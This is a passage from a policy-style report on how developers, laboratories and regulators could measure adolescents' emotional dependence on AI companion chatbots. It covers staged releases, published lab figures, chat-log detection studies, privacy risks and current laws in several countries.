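Developers can narrow some of these gaps by releasing a feature in stages. Suppose 40,000 of a company's users aged 13 to 17 have agreed to take part in research, with their parents' consent. The company gives the feature to a random half in January and to the rest in July. If 2,000 in each half answer the surveys, the company can detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on time with friends and look for rare crises among all 20,000 early users. This resembles an ordinary product test, except that the company measures effects on users' lives as well as how often they return.

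The company should invite users to the survey by text message or email, not inside the app. Adolescents who open the app every hour would see an in-app invitation more often than those who now rarely open it, so heavy users would be over-represented. If the feature itself makes people open the app more, in-app invitations would also make the two groups of respondents differ systematically.

Friendships between the January and July groups can hide displacement, because when a user in the January group calls a friend in the July group less often, both lose the same calls. Assigning whole towns or schools to January or July would reduce this problem but require many more participants.

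Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the company tests a harmless feature for significance five times during the six months, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. It should set stricter significance thresholds for the early checks and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the feature.

The comparison ends in July, when everyone has the feature. Developers could extend it by keeping a small random group on the old version for another year or two, as long as that version isn't more harmful. Even then, a staged release can't show whether adolescents would be better off without the companion.

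### What laboratories publish

OpenAI publishes the most direct figures on emotional reliance. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week (1,500 per million) and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

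OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is based on what users write, so it isn't the share of users who are dependent. It can miss a boy who can't sleep without a ten-minute chat but never writes anything that reveals this, and it can include someone who writes "you're my only friend" as a joke. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of rare cases. The estimate also combines all ages, so the rate among adolescents could be much higher or lower.

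OpenAI also reports how its models reply to users who show signs of emotional dependence. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 97% of replies from an updated version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases across the mental health topics they reviewed, so the 97% is stronger evidence that the model follows OpenAI's rules than that experts would approve of its replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test checks whether a reply breaks company policy on unhealthy emotional dependence, so it doesn't measure what happens to the user.

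The tests have since become more relevant to adolescents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes longer conversations in which simulated users try to draw the model into unsafe replies, including on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced the company's first dedicated tests for under-18s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests, including emotional reliance. OpenAI ran them with its protections for under-18s switched on, so a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as an adult may not get the same replies.

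Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of these conversations, but Anthropic did not follow them afterwards, so this could be the same short-lived relief that experiments have found. Claude is officially for adults. The 2.9% can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, because Anthropic counted conversations by topic, while OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of a problem.

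None of these figures measures displacement. OpenAI may see a user write that they have stopped answering their friends, but neither company reports how much time its users spend with other people.

### Looking for signs of dependence in chat logs

After release, a company could search conversations for signs that a user is becoming dependent. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested this on 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that were only role-play. Human coders looked for 14 behaviours that could be signs of excessive emotional reliance and, separately, for harms connected with the chatbot, such as distress or loss of confidence.

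At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but the coders found harm in only 10.5%. The two most common behaviours, sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion, are ordinary parts of companionship use. A system that warned users at the first sign would interrupt most of them, and many may be fine. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding only to repeated or combined signs, and starting gently. For example, if a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge their feelings, it could first ask what the user thinks.

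Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They entirely missed the two closest to displacement and loss of control, which were saying that there is no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the chatbot. The histories contained only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the models might do better with more data. But people may not say that they have stopped calling their friends, and compulsive use may be easier to detect from when someone opens the app than from what they write.

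A much larger share of the models' alerts would also be false in practice than in the test, where one message in five contained the behaviour. Suppose a detector flags 80% of messages that show emotional dependence and 5% of those that don't. In the test, 80% of its alerts would be correct. But only about 1.4% of the messages in users' full histories showed emotional dependence. Out of 10,000 such messages, the detector would correctly flag 112 and wrongly flag 493, so fewer than one alert in five would be correct.

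The loss of privacy is serious because the company has to analyse the conversations users consider most private. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers so that no outside company would receive the chats. They warn that a company could keep the results as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. A list of the most attached users would help a safety team, but a sales team could also use it to identify who is least likely to cancel.

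If a company alerted parents, it might reveal a 15-year-old's sexuality, or tell an abusive father that his daughter had been talking about him. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Companies could limit the risk by deleting individual results quickly and keeping only totals, which would be enough to show whether signs of dependence had become more common after an update. They would still have to ask users about their contact with other people.

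### What the law requires

The main laws on AI companions in the United States, Australia and the European Union regulate warnings, content and responses to crises, but they don't require companies to measure dependence or displacement.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require them to measure dependence or lost human contact.

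New York has required similar crisis procedures and reminders since November 2025. A Washington law passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027 bans certain techniques for prolonging minors' emotional relationships with chatbots. Scripted goodbyes would be a good way to check compliance with such a ban, but they would not show whether any user had become dependent.

China has come closest to requiring companies to measure dependence. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in if they found signs of addiction. The draft also prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact, but it did not require them to measure whether their services did so. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and ban virtual partners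 and relatives for minors.

In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require providers of companion chatbots to protect children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. A chatbot could comply fully with these codes and still discourage a teenager from seeing friends.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The ban gives companies a reason to look for serious harm to adolescents, but the Act doesn't specify how they should measure dependence or time spent with other people.
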